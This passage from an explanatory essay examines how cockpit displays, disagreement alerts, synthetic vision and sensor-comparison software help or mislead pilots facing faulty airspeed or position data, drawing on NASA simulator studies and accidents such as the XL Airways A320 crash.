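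Sherry and Donnelly's examples include American Airlines flight 903, on which the autothrottle disengaged by itself with the engines at idle, and the aircraft slowed until the stall warning shook the control column. They describe a design and a plan for testing it but report no results. A similar page for navigation could have shown the crew at Addis Ababa that the FMS kept rejecting the VOR.

Displaying uncertainty is riskier. A designer might draw the 95 percent circle around the aircraft symbol to show pilots the estimated accuracy of the aircraft's computed position. But in the earlier example of a false radio fix, the pilot would see the circle shrink just as the map became wrong.

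Plotting each source's position separately would avoid this. In that example, the inertial position would stay at 0 and the radio fix would appear 2 miles to the east, with the estimate almost on top of it. The pilot still wouldn't know which source was right, but would know that they conflicted. Some aircraft can already plot the sources separately, but this reveals an error only while at least one of the plotted positions is independent of it.

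### Disagreement alerts

With an alert, pilots don't have to look for a discrepancy between readings, but they still have to work out which reading is wrong. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, with 12 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. During the climb, a blocked tube made the captain's airspeed read too high. After about ten seconds, an "IAS DISAGREE" message appeared on both main flight displays. A false overspeed warning sounded continuously, and the autothrottle reduced power in response, which slowed the aircraft.

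The message led to a checklist whose only instruction was to use another checklist. Six crews had the 737's normal displays. The other six also had a page that marked the captain's airspeed as unreliable, showed which displays and systems were using it, and gave suitable pitch and power settings. Crews with the new page finished the second checklist in a median of 2.5 minutes, compared with 6.6 minutes for the others.

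The page probably did not produce all of the saving. The researchers had also cut its checklist to half the normal length, because the page contained some of the information. Crews always used the normal displays on their second flight and the new ones on their third, so they had more simulator practice by the time they used the new page. Pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

Five of the six crews with the page declared an emergency, compared with two of the six without it. Etherington and colleagues call this difference significant, but chance alone would produce one at least that large in about a quarter of such experiments. The sixth crew with the page descended in response to the false warning before looking at the page or the checklist, and the aircraft then exceeded its speed limit.

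NASA also tested versions of the page in three experiments with 34 crews in another simulator. In one of them, all the airspeed tubes failed together. Crews using the page completed the checklist in 9 minutes 21 seconds on average, and crews without it took 12 minutes 25 seconds. Here too, the page came with a shorter checklist. The result is good evidence that the page and shorter checklist together save time once crews know that something is wrong, but it does not show that crews would notice a silent error sooner.

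### Synthetic vision

Synthetic vision draws the scene outside the aircraft on a screen, so pilots can "see" hills and runways at night or in cloud. Parrish and colleagues define it as a combination of imaging sensors, stored geographic data and advanced navigation aids. The sensors detect what is actually ahead, while the stored terrain data shows what should be ahead if the computed position is right, so the two differ greatly in their value as evidence.

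In Parrish and colleagues' study, pilots with pictorial displays were consistently more aware of their position, the runway and other traffic than pilots with conventional displays. The researchers tested the conventional displays with and without a flight director because they suspected that following its needles might reduce pilots' awareness of everything else. The results strongly support pictorial displays when the position is correct, but the study did not test a false position.

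Such displays may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit an existing belief. A pilot who sees a detailed valley on the screen and then glimpses a dark slope through cloud may assume the slope is the side of that valley. The captain at Resolute Bay held on to a wrong belief even without such a picture to reinforce it.

Etherington and colleagues' work on loss of control describes a similar incident in a large business jet in April 1991. The captain's airspeed indicator had malfunctioned on the previous flight. On the next one, the first officer's reading rose into the overspeed range and the warning sounded, so the crew reduced power. When the captain's reading then fell, they assumed the old fault had returned, but it was the first officer's computer that had failed. The aircraft stalled before they recovered. An attractive picture, like the memory of a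 fault, could give pilots a reason to dismiss the correct reading.

A compelling display may also keep pilots from looking elsewhere. Kramer and Busquets' results give only slight evidence on this. Pilots noticed an aircraft entering the runway about as quickly with the pictorial display as with the others, but the simulated sensor had detected that aircraft, so pilots could have seen it on the pictorial display. A better test would use an obstacle visible through the windscreen but missing from the display.

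The simplest way to reduce both risks is to make sensed and stored information look different, as NASA did with its magenta runway outline. A display that blends the two into one scene hides the mismatch that helped pilots find the 75-foot error.

### Software that compares the data

Software can watch for disagreements throughout a flight and never gets bored. It can also compare readings of different kinds. When airspeed tubes are blocked, for example, some aircraft calculate a substitute speed from the wing's angle to the airflow, called the angle of attack. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, so the speed is

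$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_L}}$$

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. This speed does not depend on the tubes, so it can expose a fault they all share. But it has weaknesses of its own. If the weight in the computer is 10 percent too high, the calculated speed is about 5 percent too high, or 10 knots at a true speed of 210.

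*Intelligent Modules and Advanced Displays to Support Pilot Airplane System State Awareness* (Dillard and Whitlow, 2019) describes a prototype that checks data sources for anomalies in real time and an aid that guides pilots on what to monitor and when. Pilots who tried both had favourable impressions of their workload, complexity and usability. The published summary gives no figures for how many faults the software found or how often it raised a false alarm. Pilots' approval is useful early in design, but it can't show that the software would detect a shifted map.

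NASA's work on these pages is part of a programme on systems that use machine learning to help pilots monitor and make decisions. In the tests described above, the researchers chose each failure and the page showed its effects, so the tests did not depend on a learning system finding a hidden fault. They describe no scenario in which the page marked a good source as bad, so the time savings apply to a page that gives correct information.

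*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to guide pilots through a preflight checklist in a virtual-reality cockpit. A headset measured blood flow in the front of the brain to estimate how hard the pilot was working, and the model then chose between text, speech and a "ghost hand" pointing at the next control. In a test with eight licensed pilots, this system kept the load on working memory and perception at the intended level more often than the alternatives, which included random changes in guidance, and the task took less time.

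The system does not compare sensors, so it offers no direct evidence about raw-data awareness. It also ran on Phi-3, a small model from 2024, so it provides little evidence of what current models could do. However, one of its rules is relevant because it reduces the information to essential commands when a pilot seems overloaded. In a busy approach with a shifted map, a similar rule could remove the raw bearing when the pilot most needs it, unless the designers had classed it as essential.

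### Can the pilot check the checker?

Comparison software can reject the correct reading, especially if it works by majority vote. Etherington and colleagues describe the loss of an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 off the French coast in November 2008. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen, so the software rejected the correct reading from the third. The aircraft stalled and crashed while the crew were testing the system that should have prevented a stall.

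The same could happen with position. Suppose the software takes the middle value of three positions, two from GPS receivers and one from the inertial system. If a spoofer moves both GPS positions 2 miles east, the software chooses a position 2 miles too far east and marks the inertial position, the only correct one, as faulty.

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't protect against faults that affect all of them at once. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. At least two will fail together on about 3 flights in a million. If ice or spoofing affects all three on one flight in 10,000, that is 100 flights in a million, about 33 times as many. A fourth identical sensor would make the independent failures rarer but wouldn't reduce the number of shared failures.

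Current aircraft can make this mistake in a way that is hard for pilots to detect. In their 737 paper, Etherington and colleagues report a simulator session with two recently certified airliner designs, neither of which showed pilots the exact source of their airspeed. When the researchers blocked the pitot tubes one after another, the first failure produced no indication in either aircraft. After the last failure, one aircraft switched the captain's display to a calculated speed and warned both pilots. The other warned that the standby airspeed had failed, although it was the only correct one left. Its automation stayed engaged and followed the false speed, and in a descent it kept adding power until the aircraft exceeded its design limits.

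A pilot can check such a warning only with evidence that the software did not use. To check airspeed, skilled pilots look at the aircraft's pitch and engine power and judge which speed is consistent with them. NASA added suitable pitch and power values to its page after watching crews struggle to find them in tables. A pilot who suspects the page is wrong can set those values and see how the aircraft behaves.

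An equivalent message for position would name the conflicting sources, give their readings and suggest an outside check. For example, it could read "GPS and inertial positions differ by 2 miles; if the inertial position is right, the VOR should read 006°." The pilot could test this with a hand-tuned receiver, but would have to take a message like "GPS unreliable" on trust. A language model could phrase such a message, but ordinary software could too, and engineers could verify that software more easily.

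Pilots may not use the evidence even when it is displayed. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, students followed wrong advice although their gauges were correct. Given Bahner and colleagues' finding on prior experience of failures, it may help to show pilots a wrong comparison in the simulator before they rely on the software in flight. The message above would also calculate the expected bearing for the pilot. Matching a needle to 006° takes much less skill than calculating the bearing, so a pilot who is out of practice could still make the check, but could not tell whether the software had calculated 006° correctly.
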